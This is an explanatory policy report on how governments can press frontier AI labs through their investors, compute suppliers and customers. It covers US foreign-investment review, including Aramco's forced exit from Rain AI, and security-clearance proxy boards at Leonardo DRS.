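# How governments put pressure on AI labs through their investors and computing suppliers

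## How investors and suppliers give a government a hold on an AI lab

Frontier AI labs are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both rely on a small number of much larger companies for money and for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. Governments buy from these larger companies, regulate them and license their exports. A government that wants to change a lab's conduct can therefore put pressure on the lab itself or on a company that the lab cannot easily do without.

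Labs also set limits on their own conduct, such as barring certain uses of their models or promising to meet certain conditions before releasing a new one. Most of these safety commitments are voluntary, and a lab may find them hard to keep once a government makes doing so expensive.

### Why so few companies fill so many roles

In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to between $5 billion and $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Spending has since grown much as he expected. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026), an article on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has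 also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in future years.

Few companies can supply capacity on that scale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their lead is likely to persist because they keep building. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), their capital spending is on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Labs that belong to a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, presumably draw mostly on the parent's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have to rent most of theirs, although Epoch AI notes reports that both want to own some. They rent mainly from hyperscalers, the companies that run computing centres at the largest scale and rent them out, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

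The hyperscalers also invest in the labs. The most detailed public account of how these roles fit together is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, who obtained internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. By the time it was published, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The labs in turn agreed to spend billions on their investors' cloud services, so much of the money returned to the investors. One cloud provider saw little risk in the arrangement because, if the lab ran out of money, it could rent the same machines to someone else or use them itself.

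The same deals also covered distribution. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a platform where business customers choose among AI models, and each wanted its partner's models on it. All three also develop their own models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn how to build frontier models, and one noted that its partner saw it as a competitive threat. A strategic investor is a shareholder that is also a lab's supplier, distributor, customer or competitor, and each of the three companies has held several of these roles at once.

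The FTC's documents run only to September 2024, and heavy redaction often hides which company a passage concerns. They are good evidence of the kinds of terms these deals contain, but weaker evidence of what any one lab has agreed to today.

### Four routes of pressure

Shares can carry votes, and large investors sometimes obtain seats on the board. A government can exploit this by threatening to block a shareholder's investment, attach conditions to it or order its sale. The lab could lose a source of capital, and it may also lose a friendly vote on its board or end up with a new owner who wants something different. This route matters less for the US hyperscalers than the size of their stakes suggests. The FTC cites press reports that Amazon and Google both held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and strategic business partners are still the main holders of that class, according to Anthropic's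 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Some investors have had softer rights. At least one partnership allowed the cloud provider's executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff found that the use of such rights varied, and it is unclear how much they matter from day to day.

Capital and compute give a government a stronger hold on a lab. The government can threaten the supplier, for example with the loss of public contracts or the refusal of an export licence, and the lab could then lose the computers it uses to train its models and serve its customers. Moving to another supplier is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it had not finished 17 months later. FTC staff noted that a lab that has adapted its software to one company's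 chips would also have to rewrite the code that works directly with those chips before it could switch to another kind. A chip shortage weakens the lab's position further, because replacement chips are hard to get and a supplier that drops the lab will soon find another customer. In 2023 some developers waited months for AI chips on the major clouds.

The supplier may still refuse to act, because it also depends on the lab. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is the largest user of the AI chips Amazon designs. Anthropic is therefore central to Amazon's attempt to build a chip business. Investment analysts at PitchBook (2026) described Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties. A hyperscaler that cut off such a lab would damage its own investment and lose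 a very large customer. It has much less to lose by declining to defend the lab in public, which may be all a government needs from it.

The government can also put pressure on a lab by threatening its customers and distributors. It can tell its own agencies to stop buying from the lab, or it can designate the lab a supply-chain risk, which means declaring its products a danger to federal systems. That designation excludes the products from covered government work, so it affects contractors too. The direct loss may be small. Anthropic's government contract was reportedly worth about $200 million (Fortune, 2026), compared with revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. The indirect loss could be far larger. About 80% of that revenue came from business customers who pay by use, and Kahn found that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, however,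 must pay much of its cloud bill no matter how little its customers use, so losing customers can make it hard to pay for compute.

Hyperscalers also offer labs' models on their own platforms. A lab may not control the machines that run its models there, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* it may be unable to move that capacity to research. In principle, a hyperscaler under pressure could remove a model from its platform and keep renting machines to the lab for training. That would be easier for a government to ask for than a complete break.

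Finally, a government can use investors as a source of information about a lab, which may not require threatening them. The FTC documents describe hyperscalers having access to labs' model specifications, development methods, customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and in at least one partnership the companies placed employees inside each other's teams. An investor can pass what it knows to officials, who then act against the lab directly. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down two models after Amazon told US officials about a way round the safeguards on one of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Officials can also compel disclosure, as the FTC did for its own study without accusing any of the five companies of wrongdoing. The lab loses the chance to assess a problem and propose a remedy before the government decides on one.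 However, this route can also be useful, because an investor with technical access may notice a real danger that the lab has missed or played down.

### Which commitments each route can reach

Safety commitments differ in who can change them and in what a lab gives up by keeping them. Four kinds recur.

| Kind of commitment | What the lab undertakes | Routes that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | To bar customers, by contract, from certain uses, such as mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Sales channels, because the government is itself a customer and can make other customers choose between it and the lab |
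| Release decisions | To release a model only at a certain time, to certain users or with certain safeguards | Information, which can prompt an official order; sales channels, where a distributor has rights over timing |
| Scaling policies | To have stronger safeguards in place before training or deploying models that pass set levels of capability | Capital and compute, because a lab that pauses must still pay for capacity it has reserved |
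| Governance rules | To leave certain decisions, such as the choice of directors, to people without a financial interest | Voting and board rights; capital, when a new investor asks for different rules |

Ordinary commercial terms can matter for safety when they govern how a lab releases its models. In at least one partnership that the FTC examined, the lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own direct customers. These terms had a commercial purpose, but they would make it hard for a lab to release a model in stages, first to a few users whom it watches closely and only later through a partner's platform. They also give the partner a say in timing, which a government could try to use.

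Some of a lab's commitments are easier to abandon than others. A limit on use is written into a contract, so the customer cannot remove it without the lab's agreement. Governance rules may be in a company's charter, where changing them can require the consent of several groups. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the board, although *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A scaling policy is usually the lab's own document, which the lab can rewrite. Pressure on a scaling policy is the hardest to trace because the lab can present a retreat as a routine revision.

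Government pressure can also push a lab toward caution. In 2026, the Pentagon objected to limits that Anthropic had placed on military use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), a demand that would have weakened a safety commitment. A few months later, other officials, citing safety, made the company withdraw models that it had judged fit to release. A lab that can resist all outside pressure could keep its good commitments, but it could also stick to bad release decisions.

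### Foreign and domestic investors

US law treats foreign and domestic investors very differently. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. It can refuse approval unless the parties accept conditions in a binding contract, called a mitigation agreement, and the president can block a deal or order a sale. These powers do not apply when one US company buys shares in another. Anthropic has both kinds of shareholder. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its backers, along with the state investment funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. CFIUS can in principle review the three funds' investments, but not those of Amazon, which has a much greater hold on the lab. Competition law can force a US company to sell a stake, but only on the grounds of harm to competition.

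A government has to put pressure on a domestic investor in other ways, most obviously through procurement. It can choose its suppliers within the limits of procurement law, so a hyperscaler with large public contracts has reason to avoid a quarrel with it. Export controls also affect domestic companies. They require a licence before controlled technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and a lab with users and staff from many countries may be able to comply only by withdrawing a product. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that government action kept two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes pending legislation in Congress that would widen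 the government's authority over remote access to controlled technology. That would bring renting chips through the cloud closer to the reach of export law.

Regulators can influence companies without making a formal decision. Microsoft could attend OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer until 2024, when it gave up that role while competition authorities were examining the two companies' partnership.

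Officials can also make informal requests, which may rest on no legal power at all. Albergotti reported that Anthropic came up when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in early 2026. A company can challenge a designation or a licence requirement in court, but a conversation like this produces no order to challenge. Anthropic has sued over its designation, with mixed results so far. The Trump administration's June 2026 executive order on AI falls somewhere between regulation and request. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, describes it as resting on broad executive discretion and as an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a de facto licensing system, although the administration had not published the framework and outsiders could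 not tell which models it covered.

### The test for each case

Four questions help compare cases as different as a forced sale and a quiet conversation: whom did the government press, what legal power did it use, if any, through which tie to the lab did it apply pressure, and did the lab's conduct change? Some of the most instructive precedents, such as the social-media company TikTok and foreign-owned defence contractors, involve no AI lab. In those cases, the last question is whether the conduct of the company in the lab's place changed.

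Conduct here means what a company does, including the contracts it signs, the models it releases or withdraws, the policies it rewrites and the directors it accepts. Public statements of defiance or agreement do not count. Neither does a change of shareholder by itself, since a government can remove an investor without changing how the business runs. Where conduct did change, the pressure may not have been the cause, because labs also revise their policies for commercial and technical reasons. The timing of a change is often the only evidence of what caused it.

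A lab may also give in before a government puts pressure on it. After the June 2026 action against Anthropic, one commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Outsiders might not see such a change, so the known cases probably understate governments' influence.

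## US review of foreign investment and the forced sale of Aramco's stake in Rain AI

The US government has its clearest legal power over a company's shareholders when they are foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) uses this power. The Treasury chairs the committee, which consists of nine departments and White House offices, including Defense, Justice and Commerce. According to its annual report for 2025, published in August 2026, CFIUS considers only how a deal affects national security. It therefore cannot act as a general regulator of AI labs. It needs a foreign investor, a deal that falls within its powers and a security risk that arises from that deal.

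### Which investments CFIUS can review

*§ 4565* of the U.S. Code (2018) lets CFIUS review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it.

Since 2018 the statute has also covered some investments that fall well short of control. The company must develop critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data about US citizens. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of the following, which appear in *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations:

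- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, the right to observe its meetings or the right to nominate someone to it;
- a part in substantive decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, other than by voting shares.

The rules set no minimum stake for review. A foreign investor with 1% of the shares and a board observer can come under review, while one with a larger stake and no special rights may not. Investors from certain friendly countries are exempt from the rules on minority stakes, and foreigners who invest through a US-managed fund often are too. In one example from the Code of Federal Regulations, CFIUS cannot review a foreign partner's indirect stake because the partner sits on the fund's advisory board but has no say in its investments and no access to the technology of the companies the fund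 backs.

The US government can review a change in a foreign investor's rights, so an investor cannot avoid review by buying shares first and asking for a board seat later.

These rules would apply to many strategic investors if they were foreign. If a foreign cloud company had the kind of access to a lab's technology that the FTC found among large US cloud companies, the government could review its investment for that access alone, however few shares it held.

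### Whether a frontier lab counts as a critical-technology business

*§ 800.215 Critical technologies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, relies on export-control lists and does not mention AI models or the labs that make them. It covers weapons, certain nuclear items and dangerous pathogens. It also covers commercial products that the Commerce Department has put on its control list for particular reasons, such as an international non-proliferation agreement or regional stability, and "emerging and foundational" technologies that the department controls under a separate law. A lab is a critical-technology business if it develops a model, or makes anything else, in one of these categories. Having highly capable models is not enough by itself.

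US officials regard AI as a sensitive technology. In *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum to government departments, the White House promised to limit foreign adversaries' access to US talent and operations, especially in AI. It also said it would seek to widen the range of emerging and foundational technologies that CFIUS can address, which suggests that the existing lists covered less than the administration wanted. However, CFIUS's latest report lists chips, cybersecurity and biotechnology as examples of sensitive technologies, but not AI models.

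The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls against Anthropic may not have changed this. If the department added a type of model to its control list for one of the specified reasons, every US developer of that type would immediately become a critical-technology business. An order requiring one company to obtain a licence for particular models would probably not have that effect, because the list would stay the same. Neither CFIUS nor the Commerce Department appears to have explained publicly how the June controls affect investment review.

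Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the rules on foreign investment cover a business that collects sensitive personal data, even if it has no critical technology. Whether data is sensitive depends on its type and, in some cases, on whether the business holds such data on more than a million people. A lab with a popular chatbot could plausibly be covered.

The statute defines technical information by reference to critical technologies and infrastructure, so if a lab qualified only because of its data, a foreign investor could in principle study the design of its models without giving CFIUS grounds for a review. CFIUS would still have grounds if the investor had an observer on the lab's board.

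### The same 5% stake with and without a board observer

Suppose a foreign company with no exemption buys 5% of the voting shares in a US lab that holds sensitive personal data, and receives votes and financial reports but no other rights. CFIUS would have no power over the purchase, because the stake is too small to give the company control and neither voting nor access to financial information makes a minority investment reviewable. The regulations that begin at *§ 800.501* of the Code of Federal Regulations include a very similar example, in which a foreign corporation plans to buy 5% of a US company's voting securities. CFIUS finds that the purchase could not lead to control or to a covered investment, and tells the parties that the law does not apply.

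If the investor pays the same price for the same shares but may also send a non-voting observer to board meetings, CFIUS can review the investment and demand conditions if it finds a risk. The result is the same in an example in *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, where an investor gets a 4% stake and a board observer in a company that makes a critical technology.

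The investor in the 4% example does not have to file with CFIUS in advance, but the example's reasoning depends on a list of industries that is not part of the rule's current test. Under that test, the parties must file if the company would need a US licence to export its critical technology to the investor. A lab that qualified only because of its data would not have to file on this ground.

CFIUS may have a simple remedy for the second version of the deal. The investor can give up its observer but keep its shares, and the lab keeps the money. A lab can largely avoid CFIUS review by selling foreigners only passive stakes, which carry no votes, board rights, access to technical information or say in decisions. The government then has little leverage over the lab through its foreign shareholders, even if they have invested billions of dollars.

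### How a review runs

Most filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory under the export-licence rule, and also when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a company with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. The parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal. Of the 140 short-form filings that CFIUS assessed in 2025, 51 were mandatory.

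Whether a technology triggers a compulsory filing generally depends on its status on the date the parties make a binding agreement. In one official example, a foreign company agrees to buy 10% of a US business and receive two board seats. After the agreement but before the deal closes, the government adds one of the business's products to an export-control list. The parties still do not have to file, although CFIUS may be able to review the deal. An investor that signed with a lab shortly before a new control on AI models could be in the same position.

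The parties can choose between a short declaration and a full notice, and each has its own timetable.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | CFIUS clears the deal, asks for a full notice, opens a review itself or tells the parties that it cannot decide on a short form |
| Review of a notice | 45 days | CFIUS clears the deal or opens an investigation |
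| Investigation | 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances | CFIUS clears the deal, with or without conditions, or refers it to the president |
| Decision by the president | 15 days | The president allows the deal, suspends it or prohibits it, and can require a sale |

Reviewing a full notice can take up to 120 days. CFIUS cleared 67% of the deals it reviewed in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when lapses in government funding stopped the clock. Harder cases often run past the official limit because the parties withdraw and refile, which restarts the timetable. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those. Most withdrawals came after CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a risk and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms.

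The parties can face much shorter deadlines. In November 2024, the Treasury Department (2024) introduced a rule that lets the official in charge give them as little as three business days to reply substantively to CFIUS's proposed conditions. If they miss the deadline, CFIUS can reject their notice.

CFIUS can also review deals that the parties have not reported to it, including completed ones. Staff look for them in press reports, commercial databases, tips from the public and intelligence. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, examined 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. An agency on the committee normally has three years after a deal closes to open a review. After that, only the committee's chair can open one, in consultation with the other members. As HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes, the power to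 call in a deal never expires.

This gives companies a reason to file even when they don't have to. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it generally cannot reopen it unless the parties gave false or incomplete information or seriously violated a mitigation agreement. If a lab and its investor never filed, CFIUS can still review the deal years later, when the lab may be far more important and relations with the investor's home country may have changed.

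### Clearance, conditions or a forced sale

A review can end in clearance, clearance with conditions, or a presidential decision to block or undo the deal. Many failed deals never reach the president. In 2025, the parties to seven notices abandoned their transactions because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed. The president issued orders in two other cases that year, one blocking a purchase and the other requiring a sale.

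Before ordering a sale, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security, and must judge that other laws do not adequately protect against that threat. Courts cannot review those findings or the order itself, so a lab and its investor would have much less chance of overturning a forced sale than Anthropic has of overturning its supply-chain-risk designation.

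CFIUS imposes conditions more often than it forces a sale. It applied them to 25 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or about 12%, and cleared 15 of those deals after reaching a mitigation agreement. Most of the remaining conditions protected the government while a review continued or while the parties abandoned the deal.

Many of the terms keep the foreign investor away from the company's technology. The company may have to separate its computer networks, admit only approved people to certain projects or restrict what it tells the investor. Other terms affect how the company is run. CFIUS can require a government-approved security officer, director or board observer, or a proxy board, whose US members run the company independently of its foreign owner. Some agreements require the company to keep facilities in the United States, use only approved suppliers or seek the government's approval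 before moving its data.

An AI lab would have most reason to worry about terms that protect the government's own supply. In some agreements in 2025, the company promised to keep supplying the government for a set period, and in some it had to consult officials before making certain business decisions. If a lab made such a supply promise but barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, an agency that wanted the barred use could argue that the lab was breaking its promise. This conflict is hypothetical, and CFIUS would first have to show that the foreign investment put that supply at risk. Other standard terms, such as access controls and outside audits, could help a lab keep a commitment to protect its models from theft.

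At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Companies send it regular reports, and many pay for independent auditors or monitors. During the year, government staff made 40 site visits, where they interviewed executives, inspected records and checked who had access to buildings and computer systems. That is about one visit for every six agreements, so the government must rely heavily on what companies and their auditors tell it.

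CFIUS can fine a company that breaks a mitigation agreement, but many breaches lead to no penalty. In its account of compliance in 2025, CFIUS mentions no fine for such a breach. It lists two formal findings of noncompliance, both for failing to make a required filing. The greater risk for a company is that CFIUS can reopen a deal it had cleared if a breach is serious and no other remedy is adequate. The president could then order a sale.

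Outsiders rarely learn about CFIUS reviews because the committee must keep what the parties tell it confidential and ordinarily cannot even confirm that they have filed. A lab could therefore be working under government conditions without its customers or most of its employees knowing.

### The turn against open-ended agreements

In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House said it would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. It said that mitigation agreements in general should consist of concrete steps that a company can finish within a specific time, rather than perpetual and expensive obligations.

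It also provided for easing restrictions as investors showed greater distance from China and other adversaries, and for giving trusted investors from allied countries a faster procedure. The White House welcomed passive investment from all foreigners.

In 2025, the Treasury began a pilot scheme for the faster procedure, which collects information from regular investors before they have a particular deal to file. A Treasury official expects the full programme to begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

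The policy's effect on mitigation is harder to judge. In 2025, CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions, and cleared 15 notices with new agreements. The terminations fit the policy, but agreements also end for ordinary reasons, such as the sale of a business. The measures CFIUS adopted in 2025 still included proxy boards, annual reports and independent audits, which usually require continuing supervision. CFIUS does not publish how many of the new agreements have an end date.

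If the government gives up long-term supervision, it will have to rely more on simpler remedies, such as asking an investor to accept a passive stake or to sell. A lab would then face fewer lasting conditions on how it operates, but it could lose a foreign investor that could once have stayed under an agreement.

### Aramco's stake in Rain AI

The best-known forced sale in the AI industry so far involved Rain AI, also known as Rain Neuromorphics, a small Silicon Valley startup designing AI chips inspired by the brain. The company hoped to save electricity by moving less data inside the computer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early investor.

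Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round in Rain. Clarke dates the round to February 2022 (*CFIUS review leads to AI startup losing Saudi backing*). In late 2023, Bloomberg News reported that CFIUS had told the fund at some point in the previous year to undo the investment (*US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman*). Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, according to the data company PitchBook.

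Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. Altman, Rain, Prosperity7 and Grep VC did not reply to its questions, and CFIUS declined to discuss the case. Clarke and Reuters, in *US compels Saudi fund to exit Altman-backed AI chip startup* (2023), repeated Bloomberg's account, so neither confirms it independently. PitchBook's data is a separate source for the buyer's name, but the price is not public.

CFIUS has never explained why it objected. Bloomberg linked the sale to growing US concern about Middle Eastern funds with close ties to China. Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and Saudi Arabia was trying to attract Chinese technology companies while the US was restricting China's access to advanced AI chips. CFIUS may have feared that Rain's designs could reach China through its Saudi investor, but no published evidence shows that Prosperity7 passed on any technology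 or planned to.

It is also unclear how the case reached CFIUS. At least nine months passed between the funding round and the order to sell, which is consistent with CFIUS opening a review after the deal had closed, but the parties may equally have filed a notice themselves. No presidential order was reported, and the president would have had to announce one, so Prosperity7 probably agreed to sell once CFIUS had made its position clear. The reports do not show whether the fund had a board seat or access to Rain's designs, or whether CFIUS considered letting it keep a passive stake.

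The US government used a formal review to press Aramco to sell its stake in Rain. There is no public evidence that the sale changed Rain's products, customers or plans. The reports date from around the time of the sale, so they can't show whether losing its main backer made it harder for Rain to raise money. Rain was also only a possible supplier to AI labs, its technology was at an early stage, and it had no known safety commitments for the government to override.

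A similar Saudi investment might fare better under the 2025 policy, because Saudi Arabia is not on the White House's list of adversaries and the administration wants more capital from partner countries. But the policy's fast track is meant for investors that avoid partnerships with adversaries, and Aramco's business in China could count against the company. If Prosperity7 had held only a passive stake in Rain, CFIUS would probably have had no power to make it sell.

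## Proxy boards and security agreements at foreign-owned defence contractors

CFIUS can make a foreign investor sell its stake, as Aramco's fund did with Rain AI. When a foreign-owned company does secret work, the US Defense Department lets the owner keep its shares and profits, but may require it to hand its votes to US citizens the department has approved. Few other arrangements give a government so much say over who runs a company it does not own.

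### How foreign ownership can block a security clearance

A US company needs a facility clearance before it can work on classified contracts. The clearance is an official decision that the company may receive classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, handles these clearances for the department and some other agencies.

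A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get a clearance until it has taken measures to counter that influence, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power can be indirect, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it. The detailed rules are in section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

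While CFIUS reviews particular investments, DCSA looks at a company's foreign ties as a whole for as long as the company holds a clearance. Foreign loans and sales can matter as well as foreign shareholdings. Leonardo DRS, for example, must give DCSA an annual list of its foreign creditors, its significant sources of foreign income and any foreigner known to hold 5% or more of its stock. A company can avoid FOCI requirements by giving up classified work, but it cannot opt out of CFIUS's powers.

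### The five instruments

DCSA has five standard instruments for countering foreign influence and adapts them to each company. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, following DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Instrument | When DCSA uses it | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director | The existing directors | Whatever its minority vote allows |
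| Security control agreement | The foreign shareholder does not control the company but has a right to a board seat | The shareholder's representative, balanced by an outside director whom DCSA approves | It keeps its votes and its voice on the board |
| Special security agreement | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared company officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | It keeps the powers of ownership, but outside directors monitor its decisions |
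| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | Three proxy holders and any other directors they elect | Only a few major matters, such as a merger, the sale of much of the company, dissolution or bankruptcy |
| Voting trust | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | Three trustees and any other directors they elect | The same major matters, but the trustees also take legal title to the shares |

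DCSA illustrates the board resolution with the case of a British citizen who owns 10% of a company and cannot appoint a director. The controls are light at this level. *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide from the compliance vendor ISI, reports that DCSA tends to ask such companies for a single compliance document instead of the full set of plans it expects under the other instruments.

A Danish company with 25% of the shares and a right to a board seat would need a security control agreement. The US company then has to form a government security committee of directors and officers with personal clearances to oversee classified and export-controlled matters. The Danish company's representative can take part in business decisions but cannot see classified information.

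A special security agreement sets up much the same arrangements for an owner that controls the company. Its main drawback is that it can limit the company's work. The agency awarding a contract may have to determine that releasing the most sensitive material, including Top Secret information and certain nuclear data, would not harm the national interest before the company can receive it. Training slides from FISWG (2025), a Florida group for industrial-security staff, give as a rule of thumb a special security agreement for Secret work and a proxy agreement for Top Secret work.

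A proxy agreement removes that limit, but the owner gives up its vote. The proxy holders must be US citizens who live in the United States, qualify for a clearance and have had no previous involvement with the company or its owner. They use the owner's votes as they see fit, except on the reserved matters, and the company must be able to survive without its parent. DCSA describes voting trusts as substantially identical to proxy agreements. Corporate Compliance Insights ranks them as slightly less intrusive, which is odd because under a voting trust the owner also loses legal title to its shares.

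Under both special security agreements and proxy agreements, the company needs a plan for monitoring its emails, calls and video meetings with the owner, and another for keeping controlled technology from the owner. The main difference is that only special security agreements have a category for routine business visits, which the owner's staff can make after giving whatever notice the security committee requires. Both agreements last five years, and the company has to report on its compliance every year.

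### Leonardo DRS

Leonardo DRS makes sensors, military computers and naval propulsion systems, including equipment for US ballistic-missile submarines. In 2008 the Italian defence group Finmeccanica, later renamed Leonardo, agreed to buy the company, then called DRS Technologies, for $5.2 billion. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Finmeccanica to acquire DRS for $5.2 billion (euro 3.4 billion)*, the two companies planned to propose a special security agreement. This would have let Finmeccanica keep its voting rights and a direct say in the business.

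By May 2012 DRS had chosen a stricter arrangement. It announced that it had committed to a new proxy agreement that would let the company and all its subsidiaries work as one organisation with unrestricted access to classified information and contracts (DRS Technologies, 2012). This suggests that the previous arrangement had kept parts of the business apart or limited the work they could do. The parent seems to have given up control for better access to the market.

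DRS was operating under an interim version of a revised proxy agreement by February 2021, and DCSA approved the final version in March 2025. It is not clear exactly when the revised agreement took effect. Leonardo DRS published the full text in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator.

Leonardo holds about 71% of the votes in DRS through a US subsidiary, and public investors hold the rest. Because the Italian state owns about 30% of Leonardo, some US regulators treat DRS as controlled by a foreign government, according to Leonardo DRS's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025. An ordinary shareholder with 71% of the votes could choose the whole board. Leonardo can pick proxy holders, but DCSA must approve them before they take office, and Leonardo cannot tell them what to do afterwards.

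DRS must have at least five proxy holders, compared with three in DCSA's standard terms, and all of them sit on its board. They choose the chief executive and up to three other directors from candidates Leonardo proposes. They then vote Leonardo's shares to elect all the directors, including themselves. Leonardo and DRS can agree to enlarge the board, but proxy holders must always have at least half the seats.

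Leonardo cannot easily remove a proxy holder. It can dismiss one for gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it gives DCSA 20 days' notice. It needs DCSA's approval to remove one for breaking the agreement, which includes failing to protect Leonardo's legitimate economic interests.

Leonardo has kept a veto over more matters than DCSA's standard list contains. DRS needs its written consent for:

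- buying or selling a business or other assets outside the ordinary course of business, if the deal is worth more than 2% of the previous year's revenue or takes the year's total above 5%;
- borrowing beyond the debt target in the company's operating plan;
- selling or licensing defence patents and technology outside the normal course of business;
- a merger, reorganisation or dissolution, with some exceptions;
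- filing for bankruptcy.

A separate agreement from June 2025 gives Leonardo's subsidiary a say over new classes of stock, changes of auditor and major changes in accounting policy. Leonardo also receives detailed financial information, including budgets and the performance of each line of business, and its share of any dividends.

Everyday contact is much more restricted. Anyone from Leonardo who wants to meet DRS staff must apply in writing and explain why, and a proxy holder decides whether to allow it. The rule covers meetings anywhere in the world, and the security committee can extend it to video calls. Staff who meet socially must report it afterwards. The proxy holders meet Leonardo once a year if it asks, and more often if they all agree. They must approve a written agenda for these meetings, send it to DCSA and keep minutes. They do not have to follow any suggestion Leonardo makes.

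Leonardo and DRS cannot share employees without DCSA's approval, and Leonardo cannot recruit DRS staff unless the security committee agrees. DRS has to give DCSA a diagram of its computer networks showing which ones it shares with Leonardo. If DRS uses Leonardo's technology on a classified contract, it must tell the agency that awarded the contract.

These restrictions cost money as well as limiting the parent's control. Leonardo DRS told investors that it cannot save as much as a majority-owned subsidiary normally would by sharing staff, buildings and services with its parent. Compliance also takes considerable management time. Auditors have at times found that the company did not strictly follow the agreement or related security rules, but the government had not punished it by the time of the report.

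Leonardo had a strong reason to accept these terms. About 80% of DRS's revenue in 2025 came directly or indirectly from the US government, and DRS could not keep its classified contracts without limiting its foreign owner's influence. The government therefore changed how DRS is run without ordering a sale. It is harder to show that DRS's products or customers changed as a result, since the agreement controls who may influence the company and see its secrets but gives DCSA no vote on what it makes.

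### Whom a proxy board protects

A proxy board protects the government's secrets from the foreign owner. It also gives the owner some protection, because the proxy holders must look after the owner's legitimate economic interests. It gives the company much less protection against the government.

The Defense Department can add any safeguard it thinks necessary to keep Leonardo away from classified and export-controlled information. It also has the final say on what the agreement means. If DRS commits a serious breach, the department can end its classified contracts, transfer them to another company at DRS's expense, revoke its clearance, or bar it from all government contracts. The agreement runs until March 2030, and according to the annual report, the department could use the same measures if it does not renew the agreement. DRS gets so much of its revenue from the government that it could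 hardly survive them in its present form.

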